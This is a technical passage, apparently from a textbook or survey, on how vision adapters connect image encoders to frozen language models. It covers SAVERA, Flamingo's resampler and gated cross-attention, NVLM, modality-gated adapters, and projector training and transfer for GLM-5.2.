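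### Comparing designs on the same frozen models

LLaVA and BLIP-2 use different data, encoders and language models as well as different connectors, so comparing their scores can't show which connector is better. Published findings on connectors also conflict. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) contrasts Honeybee, which attributed large gains to a connector that preserves local structure, with MM1, which found that the connector's design hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of image tokens.

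In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They used the same frozen models with every connector, a 7-billion-weight Vicuna and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. They trained each connector only on CC3M captions.

The table gives their CIDEr scores on COCO, multiplied by 100 to match the scale used above, and the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on COCO-QA, which asks about objects, numbers, colours and locations, and on POPE, which asks whether a given object is present.

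| Connector | Image tokens | CIDEr | Captions with invented objects | COCO-QA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 576 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 61.7 |
| Two layers | 576 | 46.9 | 11.3 | 33.5 | 66.8 |
| 2×2 merging, then a small network | 144 | 51.1 | 13.8 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Convolution and pooling | 144 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 23.9 | 73.9 |
| 32 learned queries | 32 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 17.7 | 59.3 |
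| 64 learned queries | 64 | 19.4 | 31.6 | 17.2 | 62.0 |
| SAVERA | 576 | 56.2 | 9.1 | 36.1 | 82.9 |

A second layer made a much larger difference here than in LLaVA-1.5. It raised the caption score by 18 points and roughly halved the share of captions with invented objects. Merging patches in groups of four, as the GLM-5.2 adapter does, cut the number of image tokens by three quarters and still gave slightly better captions and COCO-QA answers, but its POPE score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The convolutional connector produced bad captions but had the best POPE score of the standard designs. A builder who tested only one of these skills could easily pick the wrong connector.

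The learned queries did badly, but they were trained on about three million captions, while Li and colleagues used 129 million images. Doubling the number of queries lowered the caption score, which also suggests that training was the limiting factor. The result is a good reason to avoid a resampler when data are scarce, but it is little evidence of how well one would work with plenty of data.

The linear baseline might also have scored higher with better training. Shen and colleagues' trained linear layer scored 28.6 on captions, while a mapping that only rotates the image features towards the text features scored 35.5, even though a linear layer can represent a rotation. The team built all these baselines themselves, as simplified versions of other people's designs, and compared them with their own method.

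### Reusing the original image features

An adapter can make image features easier for the language model to use while making some of their content harder to recover. Shen and colleagues measured this by training small classifiers on the features before and after their adapter. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 65.5% on the spatial relations between objects and from 57.4% to 52.5% on counting. Scores for recognising and locating objects also fell.

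SAVERA therefore uses the original features a second time. After the adapter has produced its image tokens X, a second module combines the original features, the adapted ones and the user's prompt, and computes a correction C. The language model receives

X + s · C

where s is a learned scale between 0 and 1, which starts at about 0.05. The first version of the image tokens remains in place, and the correction only adjusts it.

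The correction lowered the share of captions with invented objects from 13.7% to 9.1% and raised the POPE score from 75.0% to 82.9%. When Shen and colleagues trained the module without the original features, 11.4% of captions had invented objects, so the original features account for about half of the improvement in captions, and the other inputs and the extra processing account for the rest.

They also altered the original features in the finished system. When they disturbed the patches containing a particular object, the share of answers that mentioned it fell from 65.2% to 45.2%. When they disturbed the same amount of background, it fell only to 63.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that the system uses these features to tell what is in the picture.

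SAVERA's image tokens depend on the prompt, so it has to compute a new correction for each question. An ordinary projector can process an image once and reuse the result for any number of questions.

### Too few image tokens, or too many

When an image has too few tokens, the language model usually has trouble first with small text and exact positions. If the software shrinks a scanned page from 2,240 pixels tall to 448, letters 30 pixels high become 6 pixels high. A single 28-by-28-pixel image token in the GLM-5.2 system then has to represent parts of several lines, and the language model may guess the words based on what text is likely.

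In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the connector with 32 queries answered 18.2% of location questions correctly, while the two-layer network with 576 tokens answered 32.5% correctly. But the connector did equally badly on questions about objects, so its lack of training probably mattered as much as its lack of tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested higher resolution more directly. They cut a large image into tiles of the size their encoder accepts, encoded each tile separately and joined the results. They also added a shrunken copy of the whole image to give the language model an overview. With the 13-billion-weight model, this raised the score from 61.3% to 62.5% on TextVQA, which involves reading text in photographs, and from 36.1 to 39.4 on MM-Vet.

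A simple way to diagnose a wrong answer is to crop the relevant part of the image, enlarge it and ask the same question again. If the new answer is correct, the original image probably had too little resolution or too few tokens. If it's still wrong, the fault is more likely in the encoder, the adapter's training or the language model.

Using too many image tokens leaves less room for text and adds computation, because each one takes up a position in the sequence and passes through every layer of the language model. In ordinary attention, doubling the sequence length also quadruples the number of query-key pairs. When Liu and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels, the number of image tokens went from 256 to 576, and training took about twice as long.

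Whether this matters depends on the context length, the number of positions the model can process at once. With a context of 8,192 positions, 32 pictures of 224 tokens each would leave 1,024 for the question and the answer. GLM-5.2's context has 1,048,576 positions, so the same pictures would take up less than 1% of it. At the maximum of 4,096 tokens per picture, though, 256 pictures would fill it.

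## Feeding the image in through new attention layers

Flamingo feeds image tokens to the language model through new cross-attention layers instead of the input sequence. DeepMind built three versions, Flamingo-3B, Flamingo-9B and Flamingo-80B, on versions of its Chinchilla text model with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion weights.

All three use the same image encoder, a convolutional network with 435 million weights. DeepMind trained it to match images with text, as OpenAI did with CLIP, and froze it. DeepMind then trained only a resampler, which turns the encoder's features into 64 image tokens, and the new layers inside the language model.

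### The Perceiver Resampler

The resampler takes its name and its main idea from *Perceiver* (2021), in which Jaegle and colleagues used cross-attention to compress a large input into a small, fixed number of vectors. Letting M input vectors all attend to each other requires M² attention scores, while letting N learned queries attend to them requires only N × M, and N can be much smaller than M.

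Alayrac and colleagues describe their version in these steps:

1. Add a learned vector to the features of each video frame to record its place in time. A photograph counts as a video with one frame.
2. Flatten the features of all frames into one sequence, X.
3. Start with 64 learned query vectors, Z, which are the same for every input. Each has 1,536 numbers.
4. Update them by cross-attention, with keys and values from both the features and the queries themselves: Z ← Z + Attention(Z, [X; Z]).
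5. Process each one separately with a feed-forward network: Z ← Z + FeedForward(Z).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 through six layers, each with its own weights. The final Z contains the 64 image tokens.

Including Z among the keys and values in step 4 lets the queries attend to each other as well as to the image features. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than using the image features alone. They found no benefit from marking each feature's position in the image, probably because convolutional features already contain some information about position.

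Flamingo was trained on video clips of eight frames, sampled at one per second. In testing, it received 30 frames at three per second, so Alayrac and colleagues interpolated between the learned time vectors to cover the extra frames. Flamingo represented these ten seconds of video with 64 tokens, the same number it used for a single photograph.

### Gated cross-attention

The new blocks sit between the language model's original layers. Each block contains a cross-attention layer and a feed-forward network. If h stands for the hidden states of the text and Z for the image tokens, the block computes

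h ← h + tanh(a₁) · CrossAttention(h, Z)

h ← h + tanh(a₂) · FeedForward(h)

and passes the result to the next frozen layer. The queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image. A position that is about to produce the name of an animal, for example, can compute a query that matches the image tokens carrying information about the animal.

The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the gates. Each block has its own pair, and training adjusts them along with the other new weights. Both lines above have the form

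y = x + tanh(a) · f(x)

where f is the new layer. The gates start at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so y = x at the start of training. Flamingo's output is then exactly that of the original language model, whatever random weights f contains.

Starting at zero also determines what can learn first. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and let θ be the weights inside f. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂a = (1 − tanh² a) · g · f(x)

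∂L/∂θ = tanh(a) · g · ∂f(x)/∂θ

At a = 0, the gradient for the gate is g · f(x), which is generally not zero, but the gradient for θ is zero. The first training step therefore changes only the gates. The resampler stays unchanged too, because its output affects the loss only through the new layers. Once the gates are nonzero, gradients reach θ and the resampler.

The gates can't open suddenly. The learning rate climbs from zero to 0.0001 over the first 5,000 steps, and the optimiser usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step. Even if every step pushed a gate in the same direction, the gate would reach only about 0.25 by step 5,000. This gives the new layers time to learn something useful before they affect the hidden states much.

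Removing the gates made training unstable and lowered Flamingo-3B's overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 on the same five tests used in the freezing comparison. The drop was largest in captioning, where the COCO score fell from 86.5 to 78.4.

In the trained Flamingo-3B, the gates had moved away from zero in all 24 layers and tended to be more open in later layers. This doesn't prove that later layers use the image more, because hidden states may also grow with depth, and a larger gate may only keep the new layer's contribution in proportion to them.

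The model matches the original language model only at the start, because the gates open during training. Without an image, the cross-attention layer has nothing to attend to, but the feed-forward network would still change the hidden states. To keep the original text behaviour after training, the software has to skip the whole block when there is no image.

### Limiting each word to one image

Flamingo accepts text with several images in it, such as a web page or a prompt with worked examples. A marker in the text shows where each image belongs. A mask lets each text position attend only to the 64 tokens of the last image before it.

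Information about earlier images can still reach later words indirectly. If a prompt contains 32 captioned photographs and then a new one to describe, Flamingo's cross-attention can access only the new photograph while the model writes its caption. But the hidden states of the earlier captions contain information from their photographs, and the language model's ordinary attention layers can use those hidden states.

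This helps explain why Flamingo's results improved with up to 32 examples in the prompt, even though its training sequences contained at most five images. In the new layers, each text position attends to 64 visual tokens, however many images the prompt contains. Adding examples only makes the text longer, and the language model had already been trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

The limit on text length still applies. Each example in VisDial, a test of conversation about pictures, has 21 sentences, so 32 examples would take between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Alayrac and colleagues reported results for no more than 16 examples.

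Letting each position attend to all earlier images lowered the overall score to 63.5, likely because the image tokens don't indicate which picture they belong to. Alayrac and colleagues tried numbering the images, both in the text and with learned vectors, but this was less reliable when the number of images differed between training and testing.

On web pages, a sentence may also refer to the image after it. Alayrac and colleagues therefore had the mask select the next image instead of the previous one on half the training pages. Always selecting the previous image scored 69.6 and always the next scored 70.4, so the choice made little difference.

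### Which parts of the design matter

Alayrac and colleagues changed one part of Flamingo-3B at a time. The table gives the overall score and the time per training step.

| Change | Overall score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 1.74 |
| No gates | 66.5 | 1.74 |
| Standard transformer cross-attention | 66.9 | 1.16 |
| New layers on top of the language model | 63.1 | 1.74 |
| One block, in the middle | 59.8 | 0.87 |
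| A block every fourth layer | 68.8 | 1.02 |
| A block every second layer | 68.2 | 1.24 |
| Resampler replaced by a simple feed-forward network | 66.6 | 1.85 |
| Resampler replaced by an ordinary transformer | 66.7 | 1.81 |
| CLIP as the image encoder | 64.9 | 1.58 |
| Smaller convolutional encoder | 62.7 | 1.45 |

The version with standard cross-attention has 2.4 billion weights instead of 3.2 billion. The difference matches the size of the 24 new feed-forward networks, which contain 24 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 ≈ 0.8 billion weights. These networks, which process the output of cross-attention, appear to hold two thirds of the weights in the new blocks.

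Putting all the new layers on top of the language model hurt performance more. The frozen layers then processed the text without access to the image, and the new layers had to combine the two afterwards. The score on OKVQA, which asks questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 42.1 to 36.1, possibly because the frozen layers could no longer use the image to retrieve the relevant facts.

Using a block at every fourth layer lowered the score by only 1.9 points. Alayrac and colleagues report that this sped up training by 66%, though the step times in the table work out to about 70%. They used this spacing in Flamingo-9B and put a block at every seventh layer in Flamingo-80B, partly because of hardware limits.

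Small differences in this table may be due to chance, because each score comes from a single run. A block at every second layer did slightly worse than one at every fourth, which is hard to explain except by chance. The comparison with CLIP also varies image resolution as well as the encoder, since CLIP had trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while Flamingo's encoder received images of 320 by 320.

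A smaller resampler lowered the score to 67.9, and a larger one lowered it to 69.0. Larger resamplers also made training unstable when combined with larger language models, so all three versions of Flamingo use the same resampler, which has 194 million weights.

The pretrained language model and image encoder mattered about as much as the connection between them. Using a language model trained on C4, a smaller and less carefully filtered collection of web text, lowered the overall score to 62.8. Training the image encoder further instead of freezing it gave a score of 68.1.

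### What Flamingo achieved in 2022

Flamingo was important at the time because it could take on a new visual task from a few examples in the prompt. On VQAv2 questions about photographs, Flamingo-80B reached 63.1% with four examples, compared with 38.2% for *Frozen*, the best earlier few-shot result.

The table shows some of its results with zero, four and 32 examples. "Earlier best" means the best previous system not trained on the task, and "specialised best" means the best system trained on it. Hateful Memes scores measure how well a system ranks hateful memes above harmless ones, and guessing scores 50. The other scores, except those for COCO captions, are percentages of correct answers.

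| Test | Earlier best | Flamingo, 0 | Flamingo, 4 | Flamingo, 32 | Specialised best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 38.2 | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 80.2 |
| OKVQA | 43.3 | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 54.4 |
| COCO captions | 32.2 | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 | 143.3 |
| MSVDQA (video questions) | 35.2 | 35.6 | 41.7 | 52.3 | 47.9 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | – | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 54.7 |
| Hateful Memes | 66.1 | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 79.1 |

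In the zero-shot tests, Flamingo's prompt still included two examples from the task with their images removed, which helped by showing the model what form the answer should take.

Across 16 tests, Flamingo beat every earlier system that hadn't trained on the task. On six of them it also beat the best specialised system, even though those systems had trained on thousands of examples or more. Alayrac and colleagues had used five of the 16 tests while designing Flamingo, so its scores on those may be too favourable. But four of the six wins were on the other 11 tests.

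Accuracy on OKVQA also rose with model size. With 32 examples, Flamingo-3B scored 45.9%, Flamingo-9B 51.0% and Flamingo-80B 57.8%. All three used the same encoder and resampler, so the gain came from the larger language model and the larger set of new layers.

Flamingo was weaker at naming what a picture shows. Its best result on ImageNet was 77.3%, below the 77.9% its image encoder scored alone by matching pictures to category names. It also did much worse than specialised systems at reading text in photographs.

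Alayrac and colleagues then trained Flamingo-80B on nine tasks where it had trailed the specialised systems. They kept the language model frozen but trained the image encoder and gave it larger images. The resulting models set new records on five of the nine tasks, including 82.0% on VQAv2. Flamingo could therefore reach record scores with a frozen language model, given enough examples of the task.

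### Cost compared with input tokens

Cross-attention saves space in the context. If Flamingo had placed its image tokens in the input sequence, 32 pictures of 64 tokens each would have filled all 2,048 positions. This was a strong reason to use cross-attention in 2022, but it matters much less for GLM-5.2, which has over a million positions.

This approach makes the adapter much larger. The resampler and new blocks together add about 1.4 billion weights to the 1.4-billion-weight language model, 1.8 billion to the 7-billion one, and 10 billion to the 70-billion one. At the 16 bytes per trained weight assumed earlier, the largest of these adapters needs about 160 gigabytes during training, compared with less than one for the GLM-5.2 projector. An adapter for GLM-5.2 with the same proportions as Flamingo-80B's would have over 100 billion weights.

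Which design takes less computation depends on how much text comes with each image. Processing one position takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. Let W be the number of weights in the language model, C the number in the new blocks, T the number of text positions and n the number of image tokens. The approximate costs are:

- Input tokens: 2W(T + n)
- New attention layers: 2(W + C)T

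These formulas leave out the image encoder and resampler, the attention scores, and the keys and values that the new blocks compute from the image, which are cheap by comparison. With input tokens, every image token passes through the whole language model. With cross-attention, every text token passes through the extra blocks. Cross-attention is cheaper when

T / n < W / C

For Flamingo-80B, W / C is about 7. With 64 image tokens, cross-attention saves computation only if the image comes with fewer than about 450 text tokens. With 576 image tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, the limit would be about 4,000. The design suits large images, videos and prompts with many images but little text.

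Using new attention layers also saves memory when the system writes a long answer. Language models store the keys and values of earlier positions so they don't recompute them for every new word. In Flamingo-80B, only the 12 new blocks store keys and values for the image, whereas all 80 original layers would have to store them if the image tokens were in the input sequence.

New attention layers also require changes to the model's code and to anything that depends on its structure. A projector only changes the model's input, so existing software for running the language model may need few changes.

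### Llama 3.2 Vision and NVLM

Meta used cross-attention in Llama 3.2 Vision, released in September 2024. Its two versions, with 11 and 90 billion weights, extend the Llama 3.1 text models of 8 and 70 billion, so the image encoder and new layers add roughly 3 and 20 billion weights. That is a larger share of the total than in Flamingo-80B.

According to Meta's announcement, the company trained the new layers on pairs of images and text in the first stage. It also updated the image encoder but kept the language model's weights fixed so that developers could use the new models in place of Llama 3.1 for text.

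Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models gives the best account of the next stage, describing earlier experiments with the same design. Meta replaced the base language model with the version trained to follow instructions and kept the existing adapter as a starting point. It then used supervised training on image conversations, again updating the encoder and the adapter while the language model stayed frozen. The adapter could evidently adjust to the changed language model, but this doesn't show that an adapter would work after such a swap without further training.

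NVIDIA compared cross-attention with input tokens more directly in its 2024 paper on the NVLM models. Using the same language model and image encoder, it built NVLM-D, which puts image tokens in the input sequence, and NVLM-X, which uses gated cross-attention. NVLM-X was more efficient with high-resolution images, but NVLM-D was better at reading text in images and at reasoning that combined images with text.

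NVIDIA's third version, NVLM-H, uses both designs. It places a small copy of the whole picture in the input sequence and supplies detailed tiles through cross-attention. The language model's ordinary attention layers can then process an overview of the picture without the detailed tiles taking up positions in the sequence.

NVIDIA also tested a Perceiver-style resampler but left it out of NVLM-X because it made dense text harder for the model to read. Each of the resampler's learned queries can combine information from anywhere in the picture, which may lose the exact arrangement of letters and lines. Cross-attention doesn't require a resampler, since text positions can attend to all the image features directly.

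The comparison doesn't settle the choice for a frozen model, because NVIDIA trained the language model during fine-tuning. In NVLM-D, the language model could therefore learn to handle the image tokens in its input, which a frozen model can't do.

### Whether some inputs need trained layers inside the model

In *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) argue that some kinds of input need trained weights inside the model's layers as well as a projector. They added sound and thermal images to a 2-billion-weight embedding model that already handled text, images and video. An embedding model represents each input as one vector so that software can search by comparing vectors.

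They had already added sound through the input. A frozen audio encoder passed its output to a small resampler (16.4 million weights), which placed 64 audio tokens in the sequence. The results were worse than those of specialised systems, and the encoder seemed the most likely cause.

Tonmoy and colleagues therefore replaced it with Dasheng, which had outperformed encoders of the same family as theirs when paired with only a small projector. After the switch, the correct caption for a sound appeared among the first ten search results 46.9% of the time, down from 63.1%. An encoder's ranking elsewhere may not predict how well it works with a frozen language model. The cause of the drop is unclear because the original encoder was about seven times larger and had also been trained together with a related language model.

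Their next step was to add a small network after each of the language model's 28 layers:

A(h) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · LN(h))

LN is a normalisation step and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. W₁ reduces each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 384, and W₂ expands the result back to 2,048. These networks adjust the existing hidden states, including those of the audio tokens, whereas Flamingo's blocks attend to a separate set of tokens.

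A fixed switch controls whether the networks run:

- If the input contains sound, h ← h + A(h).
- If it doesn't, h stays the same and the software never computes A(h).

W₂ starts at zero, so the networks initially contribute nothing, as in Flamingo. The switch also guarantees that, even after training, the system performs exactly the same computation as the original model for text, images and video. Tonmoy and colleagues checked text and images on the released model and found that the outputs were identical, bit for bit. A company that has stored millions of vectors for searching can therefore add sound without recomputing them.

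With the same training data and number of steps, the added networks raised the share of correct captions that appeared in the first ten results from 63.1% to 66.5%. Two more pairs of runs showed gains of 4.6 and 5.4 points. A version with smaller networks, which added 14.8 million weights, gained 2.5 points. In earlier work, widening the resampler had added 11.8 million weights without improving retrieval. This comparison is the best evidence for the argument because it suggests that where the new weights go matters more than how many there are, though the two additions come from separate experiments.

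Thermal images enter through the model's existing image encoder, with no new image tokens. Tonmoy and colleagues trained the added networks to match each thermal image with an ordinary photograph of the same scene. The correct photograph then appeared in the first ten results about 39% of the time, up from 16.5%. Training on captions instead raised the success rate for finding a thermal image's caption from 22.4% to about 78%.

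The thermal gains are much larger than those for sound, but they are weaker evidence that the weights had to be inside the language model, because the control system was entirely frozen and hadn't learned anything from thermal images. Tonmoy and colleagues didn't test whether a trained projector or a tuned image encoder would have done as well. They also didn't compare their switched networks with the same networks running on every input, or try putting them in only some of the layers.

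All of these results come from one small model that produces search vectors. GLM-5.2 is over 300 times larger and writes text, and a projector gave it useful vision without any new weights inside the language model. A larger model may have more existing abilities for a projector to use, or images may be easier than sound for a model trained on text. Tonmoy and colleagues themselves use only an external encoder and a projector to connect motion and touch sensors in the same family of models.

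## Training the adapter

After settling on a design, the builder collects images with accompanying text and chooses starting values for the adapter's weights. Supervised training then makes the correct text more likely, and some builders add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Lee and colleagues give the most detailed recipe for a very large frozen model. They trained projectors for GLM-5.2 and, to compare sizes, for Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

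### Flamingo's data

Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo on four datasets from the web. One of them, ALIGN, pairs images with their alt text, the short description a web page includes for people who can't see the image.

| Collection | Contents | Average text | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | 43 million web pages with text and images | – | 1.0 |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion images with alt text | 12.4 tokens | 0.2 |
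| LTIP | 312 million images with longer descriptions | 20.5 tokens | 0.2 |
| VTP | 27 million videos of about 22 seconds, with descriptions | – | 0.03 |

M3W keeps text and images in the order they appear on the page. For each training example, Alayrac and colleagues sampled 256 tokens from a page, along with up to five images. They discarded pages that weren't in English, had explicit content or had no usable images. They also removed captioned images that closely matched images in several of the tests.

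The total loss is a weighted sum over the collections:

L = Σₘ λₘ Lₘ

Lₘ is the average loss on collection m, and λₘ is its weight from the table. For each update, the team computed a gradient on a batch from every collection and summed the weighted gradients. Updating on each collection in turn instead lowered Flamingo-3B's overall score from 70.7 to 62.9.

Leaving out parts of the data had even larger effects. The tests below are the same five as in the freezing comparison, with four worked examples in the prompt.

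| Training data | COCO | VATEX | VQAv2 | OKVQA | MSVDQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.5 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 42.1 | 36.3 | 70.7 |
| No web pages | 54.1 | 23.5 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 53.4 |
| No image-text pairs | 66.3 | 41.6 | 51.6 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| No videos | 84.2 | 46.0 | 53.9 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 67.3 |
| Pairs replaced by LAION-400M, a public collection | 79.5 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 41.4 | 33.9 | 66.4 |

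Removing the web pages lowered performance by 17.3 points, compared with 9.8 for removing the image-text pairs. Without the web pages, captioning scores fell the most, even though the training data still included captioned images. This is probably because the test prompts contain worked examples, with text between several images, and only the web pages contain sequences like that. The result therefore matters less to a builder whose users will ask about one image at a time.

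The quality of the training data mattered as well as the quantity. Alayrac and colleagues collected LTIP from fewer than ten websites with good descriptions. A small image encoder trained only on LTIP scored 40.8% on ImageNet, while one trained only on ALIGN scored 35.2%, although ALIGN is almost six times larger. That experiment tested an encoder, but noisy captions probably hurt an adapter too.

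### The data for GLM-5.2

Lee and colleagues trained the adapter on 131,072 conversations, each with several questions and answers about a single image. The images came from 13 public sources, and Kimi K3 generated all the text. Lee and colleagues don't mention including refusals of harmful requests.

Baseten trained an earlier GLM-5.2 adapter on even less data, 66,000 public images with questions and answers, and found that the answers had to be short. Baseten's explanation is that a long description contributes a high loss however good the image tokens are, because the frozen model would have worded it differently. The adapter can do little to change the wording, so this part of the loss mostly obscures the part the adapter can reduce.

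The resulting system could name people who weren't in the projector's training data. It identified Stephen Hawking in a photograph 26% of the time, although the name "Hawking" appeared nowhere in that data. Its most common wrong answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer. The encoder had presumably learned from captioned images to distinguish famous faces, and GLM-5.2 had learned the names from text, so the projector only had to connect the two.

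### Why so much less data was enough

Flamingo's collections contain about 16,000 times as many captioned images as Lee and colleagues had conversations. This ratio exaggerates the difference in training, because a run doesn't necessarily use a whole collection. Each Flamingo-3B run in the table above made 250,000 updates with 1,344 examples per update, or 336 million examples in all. That is about 1,300 times as many as Lee and colleagues used, since they went through their conversations twice, or 262,144 examples.

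Nobody has isolated the reason for the remaining difference, but several things probably contribute. Flamingo-3B trained 1.4 billion new weights from random values, and those weights had to handle video and sequences of images as well as single images. The GLM-5.2 projector has about 50 million weights and started from a projector that already worked with another model. The text used to train the GLM-5.2 projector was also written for that purpose, whereas alt text often describes its image badly.

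A projector's task may also be fairly easy. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data in the first stage of the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which trains only the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs. Using 10% to 20% of the pairs (roughly 56,000 to 112,000) gave most of the benefit, and scores on all groups of tests levelled off by 30% to 40%. This stage improved scores most on tests of reading text and charts.

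They conclude that the stage aligns image features only coarsely, enough for the language model to work with them. But their language model had just 1.4 billion weights and was later trained together with the projector, so it could adjust to imprecise alignment. A frozen model can't adjust, and may need a more precise projector. For comparison, *Perception Encoder* (2025) used a million image-text samples to warm up a projector before training the rest of the system.

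### Starting from another model's projector

Most adapters start with random weights, but Lee and colleagues started from the projector that connects MoonViT to Kimi. It already turns image features into vectors that Kimi can use, so they needed a way to translate Kimi's vectors into ones the new model can use.

They used the two vocabularies as a dictionary. Kimi and the new model share 95,369 tokens, and each has its own embedding for every one of them. Let sₜ be Kimi's embedding of token t and gₜ the new model's. They chose the matrix W and constant vector c that minimise

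error = Σₜ ‖W sₜ + c − gₜ‖² / Σₜ ‖gₜ‖²

This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution and takes minutes on one GPU.

The translation doesn't need a layer of its own. The last layer of Kimi's projector is linear, so for an image feature v the projector computes W₂h(v) + b₂, where h(v) is the output of the earlier layers. Applying the translation gives

W(W₂h(v) + b₂) + c = (WW₂)h(v) + (Wb₂ + c)

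which is again a linear layer, with weights WW₂ and constant Wb₂ + c. Replacing the old last layer with this one produces a projector for the new model with the same structure.

The translation is poor. Its error for the Qwen3 models was 0.77 to 0.89, not far below the error of 1 from mapping every token to zero. The cosine similarity between the translated embeddings and the real ones was 0.36 to 0.50. The translation may be worse for images, because image tokens don't resemble word embeddings and it was fitted only on words. Lee and colleagues describe it as a coarse orientation and rely on training for the rest.

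The idea goes back to *VPGTrans*, in which Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2023) moved BLIP-2's adapter from one frozen language model to another. They fitted a linear map between word embeddings and merged it into the projector in the same way. When moving the adapter from a model with 125 million weights to one with 1.3 billion, they trained only the projector for three passes through the data and measured its COCO caption score after each pass.

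| Passes | Translated start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.2 | 126.1 |
| 2 | 132.7 | 131.6 |
| 3 | 133.4 | 132.8 |

The translated start saved about one pass but made little difference to the final score. Raising the learning rate fivefold brought the score to 133.1 after one pass, so this is also worth trying. Zhang and colleagues also found that moving an adapter between two small language models of different types didn't reduce the training needed, which they attribute to the large gap between the models' embeddings.

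A builder without a suitable projector to copy can use statistics instead. Gröger and colleagues propose a method called PORTAL, which needs no captions and no training. It finds the mean μ of the image features, the 512 directions V along which they vary most, and the spread σ along each direction. It does the same for the language model's word embeddings, and then sets the first layer of the projector to

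W = V_text · diag(σ_text / σ_image) · V_imageᵀ, b = μ_text − W μ_image

The map sends the direction in which images vary most to the direction in which words vary most, the second to the second, and so on. It also adjusts the spread to match. This pairing does not itself give an image of a dog a vector related to "dog". Even so, after joint training, PORTAL beat the standard first stage in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of the standard stage's score in the other four. It did worst on tests that involve reading text. The language model presumably learned to interpret the vectors during joint training, so with a frozen model PORTAL could only be a starting point.

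The starting values also affect whether a builder can combine projectors. Gröger and colleagues trained two projectors from the same starting values on different data, and averaging their weights gave a slightly better system than either one. When they trained two on the same data from different random starting values, the average had a caption score of 0.7, compared with about 80 for each projector alone.

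### Supervised training

Lee and colleagues used these settings for all four Qwen3 models:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversations per step | 128 |
| Steps | 2,048 (two passes through the data) |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with β of 0.9 and 0.95 and weight decay of 0.1 |
| Learning rate | Rises to 0.0003 over 50 steps, then stays constant |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |
| Maximum length | 5,120 tokens |
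| Number format | bf16 (16 bits per number) |

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit, which stops one unusual batch from changing the weights too much. The GLM-5.2 run used different training software and some different settings.

In every Qwen3 run, the loss fell quickly at first, barely moved for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply. In one run, it fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the loss drifted from about 0.95 to 0.80 on the plateau and ended near 0.17. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 43% on the plateau to 84% at the end.

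The drop came around step 700 for the 8-billion and 14-billion models and around step 1,100 for the 32-billion model. The 32-billion model therefore had fewer training steps left after the drop, and it finished with a loss of 0.180, compared with 0.163 for the 14-billion model.

Lee and colleagues compare the drop to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. The resemblance is loose, because here the training loss also drops late.

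The timing also depended on how the image entered the sequence. The team's four runs with different masks and image positions, whose final scores differed little, left the plateau at very different times:

| Position of the image | Image tokens attend to | Step of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| In the message | Earlier positions only | 647 |
| In the message | Each other | 765 |
| At the start | Each other | 895 |
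| At the start | Earlier positions only | 1,230 |

Anyone who had stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the last arrangement didn't work.

### What happens on the plateau

The image tokens already lower the loss a lot during the plateau, before the drop. Lee and colleagues tested adapters saved during the plateau on 16 examples, and the loss was 0.84 to 0.91 with the image and 4.01 without it.

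The test doesn't show how much of this came from the image's content. The adapter could lower the loss by producing vectors that work as a general prompt for short answers, much as prefix tuning does, and removing the image would remove those vectors too. Giving the model the wrong image would separate the two effects, because it would keep the general prompt and change only the content.

The plateau's cause is uncertain. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes experiments on transformers trained from scratch, where the main obstacle was learning which positions should attend to which. Supplying the final query and key weights at the start eliminated the plateau, but supplying the final embeddings or feed-forward layers didn't help.

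A frozen model's attention weights are fixed, so the same explanation can't apply directly. Lee and colleagues think the projector hasn't yet arranged the image information in a form the model can interpret. Attention may still be involved, because the model computes keys from the image tokens the projector produces, and those keys have to match the words' queries.

Not every run has a plateau. Lee and colleagues saw none with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-weight model from NVIDIA, or with GLM-5.2, though Baseten's earlier run on GLM-5.2 had a sharp drop at about step 900. That run started from random weights and the later one from Kimi's projector, which may explain the difference, but the data and settings also changed. The Qwen3 runs started from Kimi's projector too and still had a plateau, so starting from a translated projector doesn't reliably prevent one.

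### When the drop doesn't come

A builder whose loss has plateaued can't tell from the loss alone whether to keep waiting for a drop. *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026), for example, describes an outside attempt to follow Baseten's method on a reduced GLM-5.2, with only 32 of the 256 experts in each layer and weights compressed to about four bits. After 1,750 steps of training the projector, the loss was 2.42, with no sudden drop.

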